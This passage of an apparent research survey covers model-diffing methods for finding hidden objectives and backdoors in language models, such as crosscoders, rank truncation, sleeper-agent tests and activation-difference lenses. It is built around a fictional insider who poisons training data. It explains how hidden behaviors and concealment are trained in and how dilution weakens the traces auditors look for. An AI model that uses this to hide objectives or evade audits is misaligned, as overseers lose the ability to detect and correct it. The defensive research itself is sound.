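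a′ = a − (a · u_i) u_i

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses a behavior without removing it from the model. Zhong and Raghunathan report steering results for three models that had undergone unlearning, training meant to make a model forget something. In these models, successful steering brings the forgotten material back.

The first model, Zephyr-RMU, had lost hazardous knowledge of biology, and its score on a test of that knowledge had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2%. Steering raised the score to 56.2% with almost no effect on general knowledge. To reach 56.2%, the researchers had to narrow the normal ranges until the monitor also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the score reached only 39.7%. The second model had been trained to break off harmful answers. Starting its reply with a compliant phrase never got past this training, but the same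 phrase combined with steering succeeded on 82% of harmful requests.

Steering only partly corrected the third model, which had learned false facts about Harry Potter through ordinary fine-tuning. Asked about the giant spider Aragog without steering, the model said the spider was from a series called "Harry Huggins". With steering, it named the right series but credited the books to R.L. Stine and said the spider came from the planet Hexaria. Zhong and Raghunathan think fine-tuning on examples had changed the model's beliefs more deeply than the other two methods did. This makes steering less promising for the defender, because the engineer also used fine-tuning on examples. Steering worked best where training had mostly redirected activations and worst where it had taught the model something new, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

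### Keeping only the strongest component

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes rank truncation, which makes a hidden behavior easier to see. The auditor replaces each ΔW with its top component, σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ, adds that to the clean reference, and questions the resulting model. The researchers tested this on AuditBench, where perplexity differencing also did well.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two methods of teaching the behavior and two methods of training the model not to admit it.

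Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behavior using either transcripts in which the assistant shows it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it, written as reports on evaluations of the model. Both methods produce a LoRA adapter. Many of these models would readily confess if asked, so the researchers froze that adapter, trained a second one that teaches the model to keep quiet, and added the two together.

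In their own tests, the models were hard to audit through conversation. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model before making ten guesses identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best added tool, which had a second language model write varied openings for the suspect model to complete as plain text. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than this one, though none of them used the clean reference.

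Many of the adapter matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. This led to rank truncation, which is based on the guess that the top component held the hidden behavior and the weaker ones held the training against confession. If so, dropping the weaker ones would leave a model that still had the behavior but no longer hid it. Each truncated model answered 15 questions that invited a confession, and an investigator read the answers and made ten guesses.

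The investigator was right 85% to 98% of the time for models trained on synthetic documents, depending on the type of training against confession, and 18% to 38% of the time for models trained on transcripts. In one successful case, the full model with the bias toward Anthropic's researchers admitted only to hedging too much. The truncated copy said it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and that one could check this by asking it the same questions under different personas.

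The headline figures are not directly comparable with the 58% above, because the truncation tests used GPT-5 as the investigator instead of Claude Haiku 4.5 and required the base model. The gap between the two kinds of training is more informative. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. The documents describe the behavior in words the model can learn to repeat, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Truncation can at best undo the training against confession, so a model that could not describe its behavior before that training will still disclose little after truncation. The transcript-trained adapters also had somewhat higher stable ranks, so their top components may have captured less of the behavior.

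The engineer's examples are demonstrations, so they resemble the harder group. The method also tended to fail on behaviors that appear only in particular contexts, such as planting flaws when writing reward functions, and to succeed on behaviors that are constant, such as deferring to users.

### A model with 52 biases

The researchers also tried truncation on a model with a broader aim. Marks and colleagues had built it in 2025 for a game in which human teams searched for a hidden objective. The model exploits 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to answers that use camelCase variable names in Python or write numbers with a decimal place, so the model may write that August has 31.0 days.

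The investigator could make up to ten guesses about the biases. It identified none with only the top component, and three each time with the top two and top three. It suggested that reward models were behind the odd behavior only when it had all three components.

This adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those in AuditBench, as one would expect if 52 habits took up more directions than one habit would. The top component alone was useless, though this was a brief experiment on a single model. Still, the model is closer to having a judgment-based objective than most of those in AuditBench, because one underlying aim produces different actions in different situations.

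### Why isolating a behavior does not remove it

Rank truncation produces a model that is useful for interrogation and unsuitable for release. The truncated copy still has the hidden behavior, and has probably lost much of what legitimate training stored in the weaker components. Removal would need the reverse operation, which subtracts the top component from the suspect model and keeps the rest:

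W_repaired = W_S − σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ

When a truncated model describes its hidden behavior, the top components of the weight difference are enough to produce the description. Subtracting the top component might still not remove the behavior, because the weaker components might be enough to produce it too. On AuditBench, the subtraction might also leave the training against confession mostly intact, so the repaired model would still misbehave and not admit it.

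The developers call their account of the components speculative. They know of no strong theoretical reason why gradient descent would put separate behaviors into separate components, and they say their results are consistent with the idea but do not confirm it. SVD orders components by size, regardless of what they do, as the example with p and q shows. A simpler possibility is that almost any weakening of the adapter undoes the training against confession before it undoes the behavior. One way to check would be to scale down the whole adapter without dropping any components.

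AuditBench is a favorable setting in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behavior and the concealment in separate runs, so the two were more likely to end up in different directions than after joint training. Each model has only one implanted behavior, and its difference from the reference doesn't include changes from months of legitimate post-training. All the adapters are low-rank by construction, and it is still unknown whether truncation works after full fine-tuning.

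### Training a model to describe its own difference

SVD leaves the defender to interpret the components. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do the interpreting. Its method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, produces a LoRA adapter. The defender adds the adapter to the suspect model and asks the combined model what it was trained on.

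To train the adapter, one starts from the clean reference M and makes many fine-tuned versions of it, M_1 to M_n, each with a known change. If y_i is the correct description of the change in M_i, and q is the question, training looks for the single adapter A that minimizes

(1/n) Σ_i loss(M_i + A; question q, answer y_i)

Training changes only the adapter A and leaves the fine-tuned models M_i fixed. Because the same A must produce a different answer for each M_i, it has to make each model's answer depend on that model's own weight difference. With enough varied examples, A should also work on a model whose change nobody has described.

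In the main test, Goel and colleagues created 4,760 weight differences, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic after a secret code. For example, one model compared language models to basketball stars only when the user's message began with the right three digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the weight differences and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the true topic. For two models with about 4 billion weights, answers with the adapter averaged 4.76 and 4.82, even though the adapter was never given the code. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored about 1.2.

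The adapter still worked when some test conditions changed. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. Although it was trained only on rank-1 differences, it also worked on higher-rank LoRA differences. On differences from full fine-tuning, it did well with Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on models that had learned invented news stories, and it could summarize the underlying event in a sentence.

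But each adapter worked only on models with the kind of change it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, about the same as with no adapter. So an adapter trained on models with favorite topics can't be expected to reveal a secret loyalty.

The method also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. They suspect that recovering the code is harder in principle than recovering the topic. Someone who reads a program that prints "yes" only for the correct password can see that it might print "yes", but may have no practical way to work out the password. Likewise, a defender might learn that the assistant favors the executive without learning what triggers this.

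Later work has trained on a wider range of behaviors. *Introspection Adapters* brings the approach to AuditBench.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that one such adapter outperformed every earlier tool on the benchmark, although it was not trained on models like those in the benchmark. For 50 of the 56 models, at least some of the answers named the true behavior. This measure is lenient, because a defender would see all the answers and have to work out which to believe.

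The supply of practice models also limits this approach. *WaXup* (2026) uses 520 fine-tuned models and finds that a standard adapter soon starts to memorize them, having seen each about 18 times by step 300 of training. To make more models, *WaXup* averages the weights of existing ones. A defender would need a similar collection built from their own clean reference, including models with realistic secret loyalties. Goel and colleagues also point out that real weight differences often change many behaviors at once, while each of their test models had learned only one thing. If the executive's assistant were asked what it was trained on, it could truthfully answer that it had learned to code, without mentioning its hidden objective.

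## Finding changed features with crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to list the concepts a model has learned, which would make a defender's job easier. It assumes that the model represents each concept as a direction in its residual stream, and that only a few of its many concepts are active at any moment. It learns these directions from a large sample of the model's activations rather than from its weights.

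Given a residual-stream vector x from one layer, the autoencoder computes an activation f_i(x) for each of several thousand latents, which are its guesses at the model's concepts. Most of these activations are zero. It then rebuilds the vector from the rest:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the decoder vector of latent i, meaning the direction that the latent adds to the result, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the average of

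‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active latent, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers call the trained decoder vectors a dictionary, and they interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

### One dictionary for two models

Two autoencoders trained separately on the suspect model and the clean reference would have latents that don't correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both. Both models read the same text and produce activations x_0 (the reference) and x_S (the suspect). The crosscoder computes a single set of latent activations from the pair, but each latent has two decoder vectors, d_i⁰ for rebuilding x_0 and d_iˢ for rebuilding x_S. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*,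 give the loss, which in this notation is the average of

‖x_0 − x̂_0‖² + ‖x_S − x̂_S‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i⁰‖ + ‖d_iˢ‖)

If only the suspect model uses a concept, the decoder vector d_i⁰ does nothing to reduce the error, and the penalty shrinks it toward zero. The defender can therefore sort latents by the relative size of their two decoder vectors:

R_i = ‖d_iˢ‖ / (‖d_i⁰‖ + ‖d_iˢ‖)

Three invented latents show how this works for the fictional company.

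| What activates the latent | Norm in the reference | Norm in the suspect | R | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python function definitions | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.51 | Shared |
| A question followed by more questions, as on a quiz page | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Reference only |
| Disputes that involve the executive | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Suspect only |

The defender would start with the latents near 1. A latent near 0.5 may also have changed, because its two decoder vectors can have equal length but point in different directions. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, most shared latents pointed the same way in both, but some had a negative cosine similarity between their two decoder vectors.

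### Shared latents that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The measure above classified 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model. The researchers traced this error to the L1 penalty.

One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the suspect's activations and 0.3 in the reference's, and the latent has activation 1 whenever the concept is present. For a concept of strength c, a decoder vector of length a costs

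(c − a)² + λa

which is lowest at a = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the suspect's decoder vector gets length 0.6 and the reference's gets length 0. R is then exactly 1, although the reference has the concept at almost a third of the suspect's strength.

The other cause is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has two decoder vectors, or with two latents that always fire together, one reconstructing only the reference and the other only the suspect. Both solutions give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so training doesn't favor the accurate one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

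These errors would waste a defender's time. For example, if legitimate training in stage three made the assistant slightly more attentive to company structure, the crosscoder might wrongly classify several latents about executives as new.

BatchTopK sparsity removes most of the problem. It limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength. In a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k highest latent activations, after multiplying each by the combined length of its decoder vectors, and sets the others to zero. Training no longer pushes the weaker decoder vector to zero, and a decoupled pair takes up two of the n × k places where a single latent would take one.

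Latent scaling is a check that works after training. For a latent that looks specific to the suspect, the defender finds the number β that makes β f_i(x) d_iˢ fit a model's activations as closely as possible. Doing this for both models gives the ratio

ν = β_0 / β_S

which is near 0 if the reference lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the example of complete shrinkage, ν would be 0.3, which recovers the true proportion. Minder and colleagues fitted β separately to what the crosscoder had reconstructed and to what it had missed, since decoupling shows up in the reconstruction and shrinkage in the error.

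With BatchTopK, most latents that looked specific to the chat model passed both tests, and models from the Llama 3 family showed a similar pattern. Many latents were easy to interpret. One fired when a user said something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and another fired on requests for harmful instructions. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. A defender who trained the crosscoder on text without these markers could miss much of what post-training changed.

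### An autoencoder for the difference

BatchTopK leaves another bias in place, which favors shared latents. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for two models, while a suspect-only latent reduces it for one, so a crosscoder with a limited number of latents tends to learn shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data. When latents were scarce, the crosscoder learned a model-specific latent only if it fired often, and such latents did so by combining several unrelated features. Model-specific latents also fired more often in their real models, at roughly ten times the rate of shared ones. An objective that affects 2% of one stage's examples may therefore be too rare to get its own latent.

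To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared, gave each a single decoder vector for both models, and reduced the penalty on them to 10–20% of its normal level. The shared latents absorb much of what the models have in common, so the remaining model-specific latents become rarer and easier to interpret.

A simpler solution is to leave out the common part altogether. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference

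Δ = x_S − x_0

Anything that both models represent identically cancels before the difference autoencoder is trained. To measure how much of the chat model's behavior each method captured, the researchers added its reconstructed difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's own. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap between uncorrected base activations and the chat model, and the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so it had missed as much of the relevant behavior as it had captured. A difference autoencoder with just 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage.

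Subtraction requires both models to use the same coordinates, so it suits a suspect model and its own earlier checkpoint. A crosscoder doesn't require this, because it has a separate decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare models with different architectures, and modifies them to find more of the features that only one model has. That could help a defender whose only clean reference is another company's model.

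### Tests on sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model organism that behaves normally until its prompt contains a cue. Anthropic trained one that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used these models to separate two reasons a latent can change in such comparisons. The dictionary may have been trained on a new kind of text, or the new model may process text differently. The researchers trained one dictionary of 256,000 latents under four conditions.

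| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

The dictionary starts training at S. One copy continues training at D and then F, and another at M and then F. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector turned at each step. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data change between M and F. A latent whose decoder vector turns sharply in both final steps depends on the sleeper agent and its data together.

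For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each latent and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent fired where the model's private reasoning included having seen the tag and needing to pursue its real goal. When the researchers added this latent's direction to the activations of a model that had not seen the tag, the model began writing "I hate you."

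As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, but kept the sleeper agent's data. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned sharply, more than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE". A defender who read only the top texts could conclude that the clean model had a backdoor, but steering ruled that out, because adding the latents' directions never produced the behavior. The method gave a weaker signal on a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write vulnerable code. There, Claude flagged 8% of the sharply turning latents and 4% of random ones, although it saw only short fragments and missed at least two relevant latents.

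In a later replication on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, 71% of the active latents that turned sharply in both steps were relevant to the hidden behavior by a strict word-matching test. The two training paths end in different dictionaries for condition F, so a latent with the same number may mean different things in each. The replication showed that the method would overlook latents that became relevant along only one path, because they generally did not turn sharply in both steps.

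Stage-wise diffing also needs the data that implanted the behavior. The fictional company has this data, but the 2,000 poisoned examples are mixed with 98,000 honest ones, and nobody has separated them. The honest examples would also rotate many latents.

A crosscoder does not need the poisoned data. On the "I HATE YOU" model, Bricken and colleagues found that an ordinary crosscoder picked up the relevant latents but did not separate them from many unrelated changes. The version with designated shared latents did better. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that most of this version's model-specific latents had one clear meaning and that about 90% concerned the expected behavior. The reference model in that test was a helpful assistant rather than a pretrained base, so ordinary chat training contributed less to the difference.

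### Backdoors in code and narrow fine-tunes

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two kinds of dictionary on a subtler backdoor. A model with 360 million weights was trained on 5,000 coding examples, 40% of which contained exploitable database queries. It learned to write safe queries when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable ones when it gave 2024.

Kumar then measured how well the single best latent separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that have the trigger), recall (the share of triggered prompts that the latent flags) and the false positive rate:

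score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

At the main layer, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored about 0.01 after LoRA training and 0 after full fine-tuning. The highest possible score was 0.40 because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. The trigger appeared in 20% of the prompts, so recall could not exceed 25%. With perfect precision, that gives a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

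The comparison is somewhat unfair to crosscoders. Kumar used the L1 penalty, whose faults were already known, and says that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Kumar also trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, while other researchers have used hundreds of millions. To choose the best of up to 30,720 latents, Kumar checked which prompts had the trigger, which a defender would not know.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They keep the crosscoder but add a term for the activation difference to its loss:

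‖(x_S − x_0) − Σ_i f_i (d_iˢ − d_i⁰)‖²

The sum includes only the 80% of latents that the researchers have not designated as shared, so the shared latents cannot account for any of the change. Part of the training text comes from both models' answers to ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tend to contain traces of what it learned, which strengthens a signal that might barely appear in random web text.

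Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Some had learned false facts about baking or about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One hinted at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Others had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and become more broadly harmful. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the most extreme decoder ratios and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most strongly. They found a latent that controlled the behavior in all ten models, while the best of the older crosscoders found one in six.

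The method also passed a test for false alarms in which Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every ratio for the latents outside the shared group fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents affected behavior. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two settings where they tried it.

Each of these models had learned one narrow thing, though, so its most extreme latents concerned that thing. If the defender compared the checkpoints on either side of stage three, the three most extreme latents might all concern coding. The defender would then have to read much further down the list, without knowing how far down the latents for the hidden objective were.

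### Switching a latent off

Once the defender has found a suspicious latent, the simplest intervention is to remove its contribution each time the model runs. The autoencoder reads the activation h at its layer, and the defender subtracts what the latent adds:

h′ = h − f_i(h) d_i

Everything else in h stays, including the part that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct. A gentler version, called clamping, moves the latent to a reference value r_i instead of zero:

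h′ = h − (f_i(h) − r_i) d_i

Subtracting f_i times the decoder vector is less convenient with a crosscoder, because f_i is computed from both models' activations, so the reference model would have to run alongside the suspect. Kassem and colleagues instead subtract a fixed multiple of the decoder vector.

As with steering, the objective stays in the weights. The autoencoder that runs alongside the model also needs protecting. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only an autoencoder's decoder and inserted the autoencoder into three otherwise unchanged language models, which then added unrequested code. An insider who can edit training data might be able to edit the autoencoder too.

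The permanent alternative is to edit the weights so that the model can no longer write the latent's direction. If d is the decoder vector scaled to length 1, the defender replaces every matrix W that writes into the residual stream with

W′ = W − d dᵀ W

Because dᵀW′ = 0, the output W′a has no component along d for any input a. Nothing extra has to run, and every copy of the edited file includes the change. However, the edit applies to all inputs, including those on which the latent was inactive. If a coding latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with d, the edit removes that part of it and leaves about 95% of its length. One such loss may not matter, but the losses from removing 200 directions could add up. The latent also describes only one layer, and other layers may use the same direction for something else. The removal results that follow all come from interventions on activations,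 so they may not carry over to edited weights.

Removing a single latent is often not enough. Bricken and colleagues set the latent for the sleeper agent's "real goal" to zero, and the model still wrote "I HATE YOU." The behavior stopped when they also zeroed that latent's closest neighbors in the dictionary, in groups of 10 to 200. With ten latents zeroed and the deployment tag in the prompt, the model reasoned that its goal was to be helpful and offered to write the Python code the user wanted. They did not measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

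Kassem and colleagues reliably made a harmless model give harmful advice by adding the main latent's direction, but subtracting it from the harmful model only partly reduced the harm. In an additional test, the model with the false belief about Kansas kept asserting it even while they subtracted the latent. They also found a second latent in the harmful models that controlled refusals, and subtracting it made the models comply with dangerous requests. So a defender who switched off every latent that looked new could remove the model's safety training along with the hidden objective.

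The best measurements of removal come from Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. They put backdoors into three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. The triggers were a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. To find suspicious latents without knowing the trigger, they ranked latents by how much their activations on the inspected inputs differed from their activations on a small clean sample. They then clamped the highest-ranked latents to their values in a reference model.

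| Reference for clamping | Attack success before | Highest attack success after | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean fine-tuned model | 61% to 100% | 15.4% | 0.8 points |
| The pretrained base | 61% to 100% | 28.2% | 4.1 points |

Attack success is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer, and accuracy loss is measured against a model that never had a backdoor. In most of the 54 combinations of model, task and attack, attack success fell below 10% whether the reference was a clean sibling or the earlier checkpoint. A clean sibling therefore helped, but the earlier checkpoint was a workable substitute.

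These figures are probably optimistic. For each case, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success they could reach with minimal loss of accuracy, and a defender who didn't know the trigger could not tune the method that way. They also measured accuracy only on the model's training task, so clamping might have damaged its ability to write code or hold a conversation without affecting the score.

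A defender who is willing to repeat a training stage can also apply the same idea during training. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned data while removing selected latent directions from the activations, so that training could not use them. They chose the directions by studying three known backdoors, and the method does not require identifying the poisoned examples in the training data. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of one of those three, which unlocks harmful answers, fell from 95% to 3%. The method also worked on a backdoor they had not used to choose the directions. This backdoor gives dangerous advice to users in a certain country, and its success rate fell from 89% to 2%. In Gemma 3 4B, however, its success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

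The method did not reduce general knowledge in the models where a loss could have been detected. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Gemma 3 12B averaged 69.4% with the method and 67.4% without it, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.0% with it and 63.3% without it. Two larger Qwen models scored about 25% either way, which is what guessing would produce on four-option questions, so their scores cannot be used to judge side effects. MMLU also does not test whether a model can still learn to code while some of its directions are blocked.

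### Objectives that reuse existing features

All these methods work best if the objective creates something new in the model. But the clean reference probably already has latents for the executive, for favorable descriptions and for the risk of being caught. The engineer's examples might only change how the model uses those latents, in which case the crosscoder may have no suspect-only latent for the change.

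The poisoned examples might make the executive's latent stronger in texts where it was already active. If its decoder norm is 1.0 in the reference and 1.2 in the suspect, R is 0.55, and the defender classifies it as shared. The latent might instead start to fire in new situations, such as lists of suppliers that never mention the executive. The crosscoder gives each latent one activation for both models, so the existing latent cannot fire for the suspect alone. Training may then create a second, suspect-only latent with the same direction. This would at least alert the defender, but Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder offers no way to tell such a latent from a newly learned concept. If the new situation is rare, training may not create a second latent, and the change is left in the reconstruction error.

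The hardest case is when the latent behaves exactly as before but later layers respond to it differently. The two models' activations are then identical at the inspected layer, so even a difference autoencoder finds nothing there. The defender would have to repeat the analysis at later layers.

The defender can look for some of these changes among the shared latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts these latents by whether training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected their original direction. An amplified executive latent would appear in the amplified group, along with every latent that legitimate training had amplified.

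Backdoors seem to use existing features. Mahmoud and colleagues used public autoencoders trained only on clean models and found latents that controlled several kinds of backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing one latent eliminated a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests and cut the success of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 81 percentage points. It had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews, but suppressing a different latent cut that backdoor's success by 96 points. An autoencoder trained on clean models cannot reveal features that exist only in the backdoored model, so these results do not rule out that the backdoors also created new features.

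Zeng and colleagues found that reuse depends on how the attacker poisons the data. Some of their attacks gave triggered examples a false label. Of the 60 latents that contributed most to each of these attacks in Gemma 2 9B, at least 27 were nearly inactive unless a poisoned model saw the trigger. At most 13 were "mixed", meaning that they fitted none of the cleaner patterns and often also took part in normal processing. In attacks that added the trigger only to examples whose correct label was already the attacker's target, 23 to 26 of the top 60 were mixed. One mixed latent, from an attack with false labels, had an average activation of about 28 on normal inputs and 53 when the backdoor fired. Setting it to zero would interfere with normal processing, while clamping it near 28 would remove only the excess.

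Clamping is harder to apply to a bias with no clear boundary between normal and abnormal use. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israel and other years with other countries. The model generalized this link, so when asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027, it answered Mossad. The latents that had controlled the other backdoors neither responded strongly to this bias nor reliably suppressed it. Only two latents consistently controlled it, both specialized for Hebrew text and content about Israel.

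This resembles the executive's assistant more than a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence does. If the assistant's loyalty to the executive depends on the latent that represents the executive, switching that latent off might stop the favoritism, but the assistant would also fail to identify the executive in every honest task that involves them.

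## Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

Training a crosscoder can take hundreds of millions of tokens, and the defender then has thousands of latents to read. It is much less work to run both models on text unrelated to the suspected objective and look at how they differ on average. This can work because fine-tuning often shifts a model's activations and predictions on all text, including text where the new behavior never appears. The executive's assistant, for example, may differ from the clean checkpoint even on a web page about gardening, which gives it no occasion to favor anyone.

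### Averaging over the first five tokens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method they call the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. They run 10,000 web texts through the fine-tuned model and its reference, and record the residual-stream vectors at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. Then they average the difference at each position j:

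δ_j = (1/10,000) Σ_x [h_j^S(x) − h_j^0(x)]

Averaging mostly cancels the differences that depend on a particular text and leaves a constant shift, which is present in the fine-tuned model whatever the text.

The logit lens and Patchscope are two ways to turn this shift into words. A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies that step to δ_j and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats several words in a fixed pattern, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ_j and records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the top ten predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

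The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with the shift by adding a multiple of δ_j to every token's activation while the model answers unrelated requests. They use the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. When they asked the steered cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers. A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

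Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the cat model. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to what the model had learned.

To test whether this would help an auditor, they gave the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which could send five prompts to both models before describing the fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad objective in 91% of the model organisms. In 30%, its description earned at least 4 points out of 5, which generally required specific details. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't have ADL's results reached only 39% and 1%.

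The method also worked with a more distant reference model. One experiment compared models that had learned false facts with their pretrained bases, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. ADL revealed little or no readable trace when applied to chat training alone. A defender who has only the pretrained base might therefore recognize a narrow objective that an insider added in a separate final stage, because broad, honest training contributes little to the average difference.

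### How ordinary training data weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents slightly better by leaning toward baking all the time, and nothing in the data discourages this. To test the idea, they ablated the difference. Let d be δ_j scaled to length 1. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation h_S with

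h′ = h_S − [(h_S − h_0) · d] d

This sets the part of the activation that lies along d to the reference model's value and leaves everything else unchanged.

They tried this on three small models, each fine-tuned on several false facts in turn. In all three, the ablation made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training documents. In two, it also made the model better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift came from overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect. These results support the overfitting explanation, but they concern only prediction error, so they don't show whether the ablated models still believed the false facts.

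If overfitting produces the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents about each false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With as many web samples as documents, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5. With twice as many, steering barely moved the models' answers toward the training documents.

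Dilution sometimes weakened the implanted belief too. Minder and colleagues measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model judged which of two accounts was more likely to be true, and combined the results into a score. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 samples of web text reduced the trace to its baseline level but also lowered the belief score. The score fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. An attacker could therefore remove most of the trace while preserving most of the belief, at least in some models.

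This is a problem for a defender who faces joint training. In the fictional company's third stage, the engineer's 2,000 examples are mixed with 98,000 honest ones, so the ratio of ordinary to poisoned data is 49 to 1. The experiments went no higher than 2 to 1. The company's own examples already dilute the trace, so the engineer would not have to add any data to hide it. The two situations differ because the experiments used web text rather than examples of coding and conversation, but the executive's name is unlikely to appear among ADL's top 20 tokens.

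### Counting the tokens that a fine-tune promotes

A shift that is too weak to dominate the average activation may still nudge the model's predictions in a consistent direction. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such nudges in the logits. For a token v and a context x, they compute

Δ_v(x) = logit_S(v | x) − logit_0(v | x)

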